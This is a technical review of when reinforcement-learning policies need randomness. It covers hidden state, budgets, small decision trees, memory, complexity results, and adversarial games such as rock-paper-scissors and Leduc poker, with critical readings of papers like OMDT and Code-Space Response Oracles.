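Other tasks have the same problem as the corridor. Kaelbling (1996) describes a robot that, under any deterministic policy without memory, takes infinitely many steps on average to find a printer. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed that the loss from hidden state has no upper limit, even when the agent confuses only two states.

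Their example has two states that look the same to the agent and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the second state, while B loses $R$ and leaves it where it is. In the second state, B earns $R$ and moves the agent to the first state, while A loses $R$ and leaves it where it is. An agent that sees the state can earn $R$ at every step. One that always takes A earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every step. The table shows the returns for $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

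| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 |
| Deterministic and memoryless, at best | −8 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 |
| Alternates A and B, at worst | 8 |

Choosing by coin flip recovers less than half of the 18 points that the deterministic policy loses. Alternating between the actions recovers at least 16, because the agent can choose the wrong action only once, at the start. All these gaps are proportional to $R$.

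Hidden state also makes it less clear what "the best policy" means. In an MDP, some policy is best from every state. Singh and colleagues give an example in which two states share an observation, but the right action in each is wrong in the other. Making a memoryless policy more likely to take one of these actions helps from one state and hurts from the other, so the best policy depends on how often each state occurs. PIRL handles this by averaging the return over a fixed distribution of starting states, so a program optimal for one distribution may be a poor choice for another.

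If chance helps, the probabilities often need little tuning. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (Winterer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem in which a deterministic memoryless policy reaches the goal with probability at most 0.5, while any policy that gives both actions a nonzero probability reaches it with probability 1. The paper therefore adds one option to the ordinary actions, which is to pick an action at random with fixed probabilities. The search still chooses from a finite list for each observation, and the fair coin in the corridor suggests that fixing the probabilities can lose very little reward.

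Some problems with hidden state don't require randomization. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, identify a class of problems in which the controller observes nothing, yet repeating one fixed action is optimal among controllers without memory. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable domains. The examples above show that large losses are possible, but not how common they are.

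### A budget on average cost

A deterministic policy can also earn less reward when the agent observes the full state but must keep the expected total of some quantity, such as fuel used, within a limit. Such a problem is called a constrained MDP, and the standard reference is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

The smallest example is a single choice between "go", which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and "stay", which has a reward and cost of 0. The expected cost must not exceed a budget of 0.5. An agent that goes with probability $q$ has an expected reward and expected cost of $q$, so the best it can do is go with probability 0.5, for an expected reward of 0.5. The only deterministic policy within the budget is "stay", which earns 0.

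The coin policy meets the budget of 0.5 only on average. Half of its runs cost nothing and the other half cost 1, which is twice the budget. This is fine if the cost is a litre of fuel and the agent makes thousands of trips, because the total will be close to what the budget allows. But if the cost is an injured pedestrian, it is absurd to say that the policy keeps within its limit. A limit on every single run would rule out "go", and the coin would then have no advantage over "stay".

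The case for randomising therefore depends on whether the limit should apply to the average over runs. A randomised policy can meet an average limit while some of its runs go far over it, but so can a deterministic policy in an uncertain environment. This is therefore an objection to average limits more than to randomising.

If the same choice recurs, memory can replace the coin here too. A program that goes on every second occasion uses exactly 50 units of the budget over 100 occasions, whereas the coin's total has a standard deviation of 5. With discounting, strict alternation can't match the budget exactly. At $\gamma = 0.9$, always going uses 10 units in total, so the budget is half that, 5. Alternating from "go" uses 5.26, which is too much, and alternating from "stay" uses 4.74. A less regular schedule can get arbitrarily close to 5. If the choice happens only once, memory doesn't help,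 because the program can't alternate.

A larger problem doesn't need much more randomness than this one. In a finite, fully observed problem, the best policy again lies at a corner of the solid of state-action shares, where linear programming can find it. The shares must satisfy one equation for each state and one condition for each budget. A corner has at most as many nonzero shares as there are equations and conditions together, and every state the agent visits needs at least one. With a single budget, then, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, however many states there are, and a program for it would be deterministic code with one random choice.

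Designers who don't want randomness can ask for the best deterministic policy that meets their limits. Winterer and colleagues compute memoryless policies of this kind with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For example, the program can maximise reward while keeping the probability of reaching a target above one bound and the expected cost below another. They also mention that several objectives at once may require randomisation, as the choice between "go" and "stay" does.

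### Programs too small to tell states apart

A short program can create hidden state even in a fully observable environment. A decision tree with eight leaves sorts all states into eight groups and must treat the states in each group alike. For the policy, this state aliasing has the same effect as a poor sensor.

Suppose the agent in the corridor always knows the number of its square, but we limit how many threshold tests its tree may contain. The table shows the expected number of steps from the first square under the best tree of each size.

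| Tests in the tree | Deterministic leaves | Leaves that may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never gets out | 11.7 |
| 1 | never gets out | 6.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |

With one test, the tree can separate either the first or the third square from the other two. In either case, the reversed square shares a leaf with a normal one, and no fixed action suits both. The best policy goes right on the third square and goes right with probability 0.41 on the other two. With two tests, every square has its own leaf, so randomizing no longer helps.

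Requiring a policy to be deterministic can conflict with keeping its program short. Shortening a tree until people can read it may create the conditions under which a deterministic policy does badly.

*Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) describes a way of training decision trees in which the agent gets extra actions that each test one feature against a threshold. The agent observes only the upper and lower bounds its tests have established so far, not the state itself, and takes a real action when it has tested enough. Its policy must be memoryless and deterministic to amount to a decision tree, because a node always contains the same test or the same action. Learning a tree for a fully observed problem therefore becomes a search for a deterministic memoryless policy in a POMDP, where hidden state can greatly reduce the reward such a policy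 earns.

Most methods can't measure how much reward small trees lose in practice, because a poor score may result from a poor search rather than from the tree's size. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this problem by computing the best tree of a given size. Their method, OMDT, also uses a mixed-integer linear program. Given enough time, the solver returns a tree and a proof that no other tree within the size limit earns more. They tried it on 13 small problems with trees of at most seven tests and eight leaves. The returns in the table are scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best policy of any size.

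| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT, two hours | Proved best for its size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| FrozenLake 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| FrozenLake 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

The solver finished its proof on seven of the 13 problems. Five of those trees scored 1.00. The other two scored 0.96 and 0.95 on the smaller versions of FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice where the agent may slip sideways. No policy can score above 1, so randomising the actions at the leaves couldn't have improved the first five trees and could have added at most 0.04 and 0.05 to the other two.

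The six unfinished problems are harder to interpret. In tic-tac-toe, VIPER found a much better tree of the same size, so OMDT's low score must come from running out of time. The 0.68 on the largest lake may be close to the limit for eight leaves or far below it.

VIPER's scores on the lakes suggest another reason for lost reward. Its teacher often walks through the right-hand side of the largest lake, so VIPER spends several of its few leaves on that area. The small tree can't copy the teacher well enough to get there, and it falls into holes on the left that those leaves could have helped it avoid. Vos and Verwer conclude that imitation is a poor way to train a tree that is too small to copy its teacher. Imitation may therefore cause some of the lost reward that people blame on small programs.

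A small tree limits the number of different actions a policy can take, as well as the number of tests. One of the problems, in which an administrator decides which crashed computer to reboot, has nine actions. A tree with eight deterministic leaves must omit at least one, while a random policy uses all nine. In principle, the best small tree can therefore be worse than acting at random, although this didn't happen on any of the 13 problems.

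All these problems have a few thousand states at most, and OMDT needs the complete transition probabilities, which nobody has for a racing simulator. The results show that small deterministic trees can be nearly optimal, but not that they usually are. Ringer and Tokic's half-cheetah tree was learned by imitating its teacher, so we can't tell how much a better search would narrow the gap between them.

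### Memory in place of chance

In both examples of hidden state, giving the policy memory earned more than having it flip a coin, and it kept the policy deterministic. Memory also suits PIRL, whose policies were functions of the history from the start. But the choice of what the program stores matters a great deal.

The racing programs use only the last five readings. Verma and colleagues chose this window to match a standard practice in PID control, where the accumulated error is reset automatically. Five readings are enough to show whether the engine is speeding up, but they don't include a bend that the car passed half a lap ago. A longer window wouldn't help in the three-square corridor, where every observation is the same. Once the window was full, a program that read only past observations would get identical inputs at every step and repeat the same action forever. The alternating program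 works because it uses its own last action. The formal PIRL problem allows this, but the racing sketch doesn't pass past actions to the program.

In *My Brain is Full* (1999), Lusena, Li and colleagues searched for policies with a fixed number of memory states. Each policy maps an observation and a memory state to an action and a new memory state. The search determines what the memory records, which may be the last observation, the time or something less obvious, depending on what earns the most. The state machines that Inala and colleagues used to drive a car out of a tight parking space work in much the same way, with modes as the memory.

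*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) uses decision trees to represent policies that already have a finite memory. These trees have to reproduce the policy exactly, whereas an ordinary classification tree may make a few mistakes.

Adding a little memory where it matters is often enough. Winterer and colleagues use the example of a space shuttle that carries goods between two stations and can see a station only when facing it. In empty space, the shuttle has to remember which station comes next. Their method finds states that share an observation but must have been reached through different previous observations or actions. It then gives those states separate labels so that a memoryless policy can tell them apart. This is equivalent to remembering one step, but only where that step makes a difference.

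Memory is no substitute for chance when an opponent can work out the program's next move, because the opponent can follow the same alternation.

### What memory adds to a proof

Lusena and colleagues point out that a policy with $k$ memory states is the same as a memoryless policy on a larger problem, whose states each pair an original state with a memory state. A verifier therefore has up to $k$ times as many states to cover. The alternating program has six pairs, three squares times two possible last moves. Checking them by hand takes a minute and proves that the agent gets out within six steps from any of them.

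Using the coin requires only three states, but the property is weaker because the agent gets out with probability 1 without any number of steps being certain to be enough. With a fair coin, about 5% of runs are still going after 30 steps. For this corridor, doubling the number of states is clearly the better choice.

The trade-off is worse when the memory is a window of past readings. If each engine reading had 100 possible values, remembering the four readings before the latest would multiply the number of states by 100<sup>4</sup>, or 100 million. An SMT solver may need far less work than that suggests, because it can treat each reading as a continuous variable instead of listing the states one by one. This let the smoothness proof for the racing program cover six consecutive readings at once.

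A verifier may raise false alarms if it includes pairs of squares and memory states that can't occur, as it may with impossible hidden states in recurrent networks. When the agent starts on the first square with "right" as its next move and no move fails, it is never on the third square with "left" as its next move. From that pair, the agent would need six steps to get out, so a verifier that included it would reject the true claim that the agent gets out within three steps. To prove the claim, the verifier must first determine which memory states can occur on which squares. For a car, this means modelling which sequences of engine readings are physically possible.

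### Finding the best small controller

Even if a good small program exists, finding the best one can take an impractical amount of computation. For POMDPs that run indefinitely, no algorithm can always find the best policy if the policy's memory is unlimited. Limiting the memory makes the problem solvable in principle, but it is usually still NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

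Vlassis and colleagues set out what is known, for different kinds of controller, about whether some controller of that kind can keep the expected cost at or below a given target.

| Controller | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One fixed action | Easy, by trying each action |
| Deterministic and memoryless | NP-complete |
| Deterministic with limited memory | NP-complete, and NP-hard even with full observation |
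| Stochastic, with or without limited memory | NP-hard, and possibly harder than NP-complete |

The result for memoryless policies is credited to Littman (1994) and to an earlier paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. The hardness result under full observation comes from a 1998 paper by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk. It matters most for short programs, because it means a small controller can be hard to find even with a perfect sensor.

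"NP-complete" means that the problem is NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check. Checking a deterministic controller means solving a set of linear equations. Vlassis and colleagues themselves proved the result for stochastic controllers, and the corridor shows where the extra difficulty comes from. The best probability there is $2 - \sqrt{2}$, which no finite decimal expresses exactly. They prove that an exact answer for stochastic controllers would also settle whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number. The sum can be extremely close to the whole number, and nobody has proved that a quick check always exists.

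This gives deterministic programs an advantage in theory, but a small one in practice. If a designer uses a fair coin instead of the optimal biased one, the probabilities are simple fractions again, and the corridor takes a third of a step longer on average. Vlassis and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find an approximately optimal stochastic controller.

Even deterministic programs are hard to find, as OMDT's running times show. OMDT took two seconds to find the best tree and prove it optimal for the lake with 16 states, and 98 seconds for the one with 64. For the lake with 144 states, two hours weren't enough. Larger problems require heuristics, which may miss a better program of the same size.

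Spare memory helps such heuristics. Lusena and colleagues ran three of them on ten small POMDPs, 100 times each, with different numbers of memory states. When they allowed more memory than an optimal policy needs, the searches took longer but were more likely to find an optimal policy. This seems to conflict with keeping the number of states as low as possible for verification. One could perhaps do both by searching with spare memory and then deleting the memory states that the finished policy can never reach, which would not change its behaviour.

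## Deterministic programs against opponents

A deterministic program can use memory instead of randomness when part of the state is hidden, but this does not work against an opponent who knows the program and can keep track of its memory.

### Why rock-paper-scissors needs chance

Suppose rock-paper-scissors is scored as a zero-sum game, with one point for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a draw. A deterministic program's throw depends only on the previous throws, which both players can see. So however complicated the program is, an opponent with a copy can run it before each throw, play whatever beats the result, and win every throw of a 1,000-throw match.

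In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) posted the code of freqbot2, a sample player for a contest he was organising. It counts the opponent's throws and plays whatever beats the most common one. Working through its rules for ties, we find that it loses every throw to an opponent who repeats the cycle paper, rock, rock, scissors, scissors, paper.

A mixed strategy gives each available strategy a probability and draws one at random. In a single throw of rock, paper, scissors, playing each with probability one third has an expected score of zero whatever the opponent does. An opponent can exploit any other mixture. If a player throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, an opponent who always throws paper wins half the throws and loses a quarter, gaining 0.25 points per throw on average. This is the mixture's exploitability, the most an opponent can expect to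 gain against it. Exploitability is 1 for always playing rock and 0 for the uniform mixture.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. No pair of fixed throws is an equilibrium, because a player who isn't winning could switch to the throw that beats their opponent's.

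The uniform player is safe, but it gains no advantage over weak players. Billings barred it from his contest, explaining that it would finish near the middle because it "cannot exploit the weaker programs". To win, a program has to predict its opponent's next move, and acting on those predictions can make the program predictable too.

Randomness protects a policy against opponents who adapt or who have read its code. This doesn't contradict the theorem that some deterministic policy is optimal in an MDP. An opponent whose strategy never changes, even one who randomises, is part of the environment, so some deterministic policy with enough memory is a best reply.

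### A secret seed

How easily an opponent can predict a program depends on what the opponent knows. In a recent test, a language-model agent beat freqbot2 by an average of 936.5 throws out of 1,000. The same agent lost by 28.5 to pibot, although pibot plays a fixed sequence and would lose every time to an opponent who knew it.

A designer might therefore keep the program deterministic but unpredictable by giving it a secret seed and a pseudorandom generator that expands the seed into a long sequence of throws. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) worked out how much protection this gives in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. In equilibrium, each player flips a fair coin every round, so each needs 1,000 random bits for 1,000 rounds.

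Suppose a player's only source of randomness in a 1000-round game is a 128-bit seed. An opponent with unlimited computing power can work out what each of the 2<sup>128</sup> possible seeds would play next, bet on the most common move, and then rule out every seed that doesn't match what the player did. In the opponent's worst case, the remaining seeds split evenly each time, so the opponent breaks even for 128 rounds while learning one bit per round. Only one seed is then left, and the opponent wins the other 872 rounds. In general, a player with $(1-\gamma)n$ random bits for $n$ rounds can expect to lose at least $\gamma$ per round.

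No real opponent can list 2<sup>128</sup> seeds. Budinich and Fortnow proved that when both players are limited to polynomial time, short seeds can sustain an approximate equilibrium if and only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved that they exist. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended the main results to every repeated two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires randomness.

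The objection is mostly right if the generator is good and the seed stays secret. Neither condition held in Billings's contest. Entrants who brought their own generator had to use a fixed seed so that he could reproduce the results. Tim Dierks submitted Nostradamus, a program that reverse-engineered the random-number function on the contest computer and scored 100% against the uniform player. Billings congratulated him but kept the program out of the official event.

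Publishing the code for an audit removes whatever protection came from hiding the algorithm. Arkin, Hill and colleagues (1999) described an online poker site that published its card-shuffling code to show that the game was fair. The code took its seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight, which allows only 86.4 million shuffles. They synchronised their clock with the server's, which cut the number of possible shuffles to about 200,000. Five visible cards were then enough to identify the shuffle, and therefore every other player's hand, during the game. They still recommended publishing the algorithm if it is sound and the players can't determine the seed.

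The same approach should work for a policy, with a long seed drawn afresh for each match and perhaps released afterwards so that investigators can replay the game. But it gives up most of what made the deterministic program attractive to an auditor. To anyone without the seed, the policy is stochastic, because the published code alone no longer determines what the program will do next. A proof therefore has to cover every possible seed.

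### Code-Space Response Oracles

The choice of program can also be random. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a method (CSRO) that builds up a pool of programs and a mixed strategy over them. An "oracle" here is a procedure that finds a good reply to a given strategy, whereas in earlier sections it meant a policy for a program to imitate.

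The method starts with a single program and then repeats these steps:

1. Every program in the pool plays every other, and the results go into a table.
2. A solver treats the table as a game in which each player picks a program, and calculates the equilibrium mixture.
3. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules of the game and either the source code of the programs in the mixture or a summary of it. It writes a new program intended to beat the mixture.
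4. The new program plays against the mixture, and the model may revise it in light of the score.
5. The new program joins the pool.

For example, in a single throw of rock-paper-scissors, if the first program always plays rock, the best reply always plays paper. The equilibrium between these two programs puts all its weight on paper, so the next program always plays scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third. Each program is deterministic and trivial to read, yet no opponent can exploit the mixture.

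Drawing a program at random works less well over 1,000 throws if the player draws only once and keeps that program for the whole match. After one throw, an opponent who knew the three programs would know which one was playing. Twenty rounds of the method produce a pool of 21 programs. If they were all deterministic, an opponent with their source code could predict the most common next throw among the remaining candidates. Each wrong prediction would rule out at least a third of them, so the opponent would make at most seven wrong predictions and win at least 993 throws. A draw from 21 programs contains less than five bits of randomness, far too little for a long match, so it matters a lot whether the programs themselves randomise.

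### What happened over 1,000 throws

Hennes and colleagues tested the mixtures on the benchmark from *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023), which consists of 43 hand-written programs from past competitions, some of them deliberately weak. A player's return is its wins minus its losses over 1,000 throws. Its exploitability within the population is its average loss to the one of the 43 programs that does best against it, and its aggregate score is its average return minus this exploitability.

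Several variants of CSRO ran for 20 iterations. In linear refinement, the language model rewrites a losing program up to ten times. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system, uses a language model to modify many programs in parallel and favours those that score well. The table also includes three earlier or rival approaches.

| Player | Average return | Exploitability within the population | Aggregate score |
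|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| CSRO with linear refinement | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, single attempt, no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| Language model picks each throw (27 billion parameters) | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Language model picks each throw (70 billion parameters) | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation, a learning algorithm | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
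| Same loop with neural policies instead of programs | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

The programs did far better than the neural policies from the same kind of loop, but that neural baseline was weak, so the result is little evidence about programs and networks in general. Contextual regret minimisation, which Lanctot and colleagues had tested earlier, beat every CSRO variant on average aggregate score, and the language models that pick each throw are neural policies too. The programs take much less computation to use than the language-model agents, which need 1,000 model calls per match.

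AlphaEvolve's low exploitability is also less certain than it looks. Hennes and colleagues report a margin of ±20.3 for AlphaEvolve and ±10.6 for linear refinement, so the two variants may not differ in exploitability. According to the main results table, all results are averages of five runs, but a more detailed table lists only three for AlphaEvolve.

These figures all understate true exploitability, because they cover only 43 opponents, none of which had the player's source code. The results also depend heavily on the choice of opponents. In the third row, the model wrote programs without being told anything about the pool, and they won comfortably on average but lost very badly to at least one opponent.

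### Do the programs flip coins?

The paper includes the program with the best average return, 238.3. This program calls a random-number generator to choose its first throw and to break ties, and it would also throw at random if it had no prediction. According to its comments, the random tie-breaking is meant to make it harder to predict. Unlike the noise in the quadruped program, this randomness has an obvious use.

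But it may not provide much protection. The program has 32 predictors that each guess the opponent's next throw. It weights each guess by the fifth power of the predictor's recent score, so a predictor with twice the score of another has 32 times the influence. The weighted totals will rarely be exactly equal once the match is under way. Ties inside individual predictors are probably more common, but they matter only if they change the overall vote. An opponent with the code could probably predict many of the throws, though nobody has tested this.

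Hennes and colleagues call such programs interpretable, and a programmer can follow each part of this one. But the program is more than 300 lines long, and its next throw depends on scores built up over the whole match, so a reader would have little chance of predicting that throw without running the code. Hennes and colleagues also call the program's reasoning "transparent and verifiable", but they prove no properties of it.

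### Poker without bluffing at random

The second test was Leduc hold'em, a version of poker with six cards (two jacks, two queens and two kings). Each player gets one private card, and both share one public card. Each hand has two rounds of betting, and a match lasts 100 hands. The table shows average returns against three opponents. One plays an equilibrium strategy calculated by CFR+, a standard algorithm for such games. The other two call and fold, respectively, whenever they can.

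| Player | Against equilibrium | Against always call | Against always fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 |
| CSRO with linear refinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 |
| Neural policies | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| Equilibrium player | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 |

AlphaEvolve's mixture won far more from the player that always calls than the equilibrium player did, and it lost only 4.4 to the equilibrium player. Hennes and colleagues report this 4.4 as the mixture's exploitability within the population. But the equilibrium player doesn't adapt to exploit its opponent's weaknesses, so a player trained specifically to beat the mixture might win much more.

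The best Leduc program in the paper makes no random choices. It estimates the value of each action and takes the highest. Let $e$ be the share of the pot it expects to win if nobody folds, and $f$ its estimate of how often the opponent folds to a raise. Suppose it acts first with one unit from each player in the pot, as in the sample data that the model received. Checking (staying in without adding money) is then worth $2e$, and raising by two units is worth

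$$2f + (1-f)(6e - 2).$$

On the first hand, the program has no data on the opponent and sets $f$ to 0.33. Its method gives an $e$ of 1/3 with a jack, 1/2 with a queen and 2/3 with a king.

| Card | Value of checking | Value of raising | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 0.67 | 0.66 | Check |
| Queen | 1.00 | 1.33 | Raise |
| King | 1.33 | 2.00 | Raise |

An opponent who has read the code therefore knows that a check means a jack. If the opponent folds to one opening raise, $f$ rises to 0.5 and the program starts raising with jacks as well. These raises are bluffs, but the opponent can calculate and influence when they happen. A player who sometimes checked with a king would reveal less. Drawing a program from a mixture helps here too, because the opponent doesn't know at first which program is playing.

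As in the cheetah program, the comments can be misleading. The opening comment describes a "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the code has no such parameter.

Both test games are very small. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method scales to StarCraft, a real-time strategy game with a vast number of possible situations. A language model would have to read a description of the game state and the opponents' strategies, and both could become too long for it.

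### Teams of decision trees

Earlier, *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER's decision trees to teams of agents. The paper's simpler algorithm, IVIPER, extracts one tree at a time while all the other agents keep their neural policies. Each tree therefore learns to work with networks, although its teammates will eventually be trees too.

MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before adding a level to one agent's tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do. It then drops training examples in which too few agents would act correctly, since one agent's good move may be useless if its teammates fail. It also changes VIPER's weights to reflect how much an agent's choice matters on average over the other agents' possible actions.

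The difference was clearest in a game called physical deception. Two defenders know which of two targets is real, and an adversary doesn't. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets. The IVIPER trees mostly used information about the real target, which can leave the other target uncovered and helps the adversary work out which is real. The MAVIPER trees usually divided the targets between the defenders. Against a range of opponents, the MAVIPER defenders' success rate was 0.44 higher than the IVIPER defenders'.

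A deterministic policy can hide information in this case. If the first defender always covers one target and the second always covers the other, their movements are the same whichever target is real, so the adversary learns nothing from them. In poker, by contrast, a player who acted the same way with every card would hide their cards but waste the good ones.

In all three test games, a MAVIPER decision tree at most six levels deep kept at least 75% of the original performance when it replaced one agent's network. The opponents were other trees and the neural policies. None was trained to beat the finished trees, so the results don't measure exploitability.

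### Programs that read each other's code

Being predictable can also be an advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds on program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. Consider the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, they get 3 points each. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most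 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though both programs are deterministic and public.

Cooperation based on comparing program text is fragile, because renaming a single variable ends it. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, instead cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that each can find this proof, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. However, no algorithm can determine how every possible program will behave.

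Lin and colleagues therefore use a language model to read the code. Their method takes the other agent's program as given and has the model rewrite its own agent's program in response, using game scores and tests that check whether the code runs. This replaces proof with the model's judgement, which can be wrong. They applied the method to simple coordination games and a foraging task that requires cooperation. They acknowledge that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had already published the central idea.

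None of this helps in rock-paper-scissors, where the players have nothing to gain from cooperating and any deterministic program that an opponent can read and run will lose. Hubáček and colleagues found a similar divide in repeated games where players don't read each other's code. In zero-sum games that require randomness, the number of random bits the players need grows with the number of rounds. But if each player has some equilibrium that gives them a higher payoff than the minimum their opponents could force on them, a fixed number of random bits can be enough for any number of rounds.

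## How stochastic policies are written as programs and verified

Any program becomes stochastic when it calls a random-number generator, as the quadruped controller did by accident. The reader then has to work out from the code how likely each action is. Other kinds of program give the probabilities, or a formula for them, explicitly. The choice of form affects how hard it is to prove anything about the policy.

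### Probabilities at the leaves of a tree

The smallest change to a decision tree is to give each leaf a probability for every action instead of a single action. For the corridor with one reversed square, the best tree of this kind with a single test is:

```
if square > 2 then right
else right with probability 0.41, left with probability 0.59
```

*An Anytime Algorithm for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2013) calls this a stochastic decision tree but uses the probabilities for a different purpose. Its algorithm refines the tree gradually, and each probability expresses a belief that the action will prove to be the best one after further refinement.

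Methods that search for the best tree usually rule out leaves that choose actions at random. The OMDT method of Vos and Verwer has a yes-or-no variable for each action at each leaf and requires exactly one "yes" per leaf. Allowing fractions there would not be enough, because the share of time the agent spends taking an action in a state would be the leaf's probability for that action multiplied by the share of time spent in that state. Both are unknown, and a linear program can't multiply two unknowns.

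*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) also puts one action at each leaf, but when that action is unavailable in the current state, the policy picks uniformly at random from the available ones. The policy can therefore act randomly even though the tree shows only one action at each leaf, and a reader who doesn't know this rule will mistake it for a deterministic policy.

### Drawing a whole program at random

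A designer can also keep the programs deterministic and pick one at random, as in the mixtures for rock-paper-scissors. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) describes how to follow such a mixture one step at a time. Each program is a tree that gives an action, branches on the next observation, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps.

Suppose three trees have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two start with "left" and the third with "right". The agent goes left with probability 0.8. If it does, it discards the third tree and rescales the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375. It then moves to the branch for its new observation and repeats the procedure. The actions have the same probabilities as if the agent had drawn one tree at the start and followed it throughout.

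Mixtures of this kind can express any stochastic policy over a fixed number of steps, but they may need very many trees. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each of ten steps needs 1,024, one for each sequence of results. Choosing at random from a short list of simple programs can't replace such a policy. In the corridor, "always left" and "always right" both leave the agent stuck, so choosing between them at random once at the start doesn't help, but choosing again at every step gets the agent out.

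### Formulas that give probabilities

In a tree, the probabilities jump at each threshold. A formula can change them gradually. Dutta, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *S-REINFORCE*, train a neural network that outputs action probabilities and, from the 400th training episode, fit formulas to its latest outputs every ten episodes. The fitting uses genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas, mutates and recombines them, and favours those that fit best. For CartPole, the best result was:

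$$P(\text{left}) = 0.52 - 2 \times \text{angle} - 0.595 \times \text{angular velocity}$$

$$P(\text{right}) = 0.48 + 2 \times \text{angle} + 0.595 \times \text{angular velocity}$$

If the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right and isn't rotating, the agent pushes right with probability 0.68, which moves the cart back under the pole.

Such a formula gives values outside the range from 0 to 1 if its inputs are large enough. Dutta and colleagues replace negative probabilities with 0.5, which seems a strange choice. When the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right and is falling at an angular velocity of 0.5, the probability of pushing left is 0.02. At 0.6, the formula gives −0.04, which the replacement raises to 0.5, so the agent becomes far more likely to push the wrong way when the pole falls faster. Replacing negative values with 0 would avoid this.

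The problem is larger in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up the free end of a two-link pendulum. By my calculation, the printed formulas give valid probabilities only while the second joint's speed is between about −5.1 and 1.2, but the environment allows speeds from −28.27 to 28.27.

The method scored 198 on CartPole, compared with 189 for the same learning algorithm without formulas. But the network chose most of the actions during training, so these scores don't show how well the formulas would do alone.

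The formulas for the simulated moon landing show why it is still useful to print a policy. The actions are numbers, so the policy gives a mean and a standard deviation for each engine control. The mean for the side engines is a product, and one of its factors is a sensor that reads 0 until a leg touches the ground. In flight, the mean is therefore 0 and the standard deviation is 0.01, but the side engines only fire when the action is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The craft almost never uses them in the air, which would be much harder to discover from a network's weights and may partly explain why the method scored −275 on this task.

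Formulas can also be unreadable. In a molecule-building task, the state has 1,024 bits and the policy needs 45 formulas. Some of the printed ones contain cosines of sums of cosines.

### Blending a few readable experts

*Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) starts from rules of the form "if the state is close to this example, do this action". Each example is a state the agent visited during training, so a person can look at it. When the researchers instead let gradient descent adjust the examples freely, the policy became significantly harder to interpret.

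The finished policy takes a weighted average of the rules' actions instead of choosing one rule. Each rule's weight shrinks with distance from its example, and a default action of zero has a fixed weight of 1. If two rules have weights of 3 and 1, the total is 5, so the result is 0.6 times the first action plus 0.2 times the second. Far from every example, the rule weights are nearly zero and so is the action, which also lets a reader recognize when the policy is in an unfamiliar state.

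The policy adds normally distributed noise to this average, with the same spread in every state. It can't represent a choice between two quite different actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, because it still averages them.

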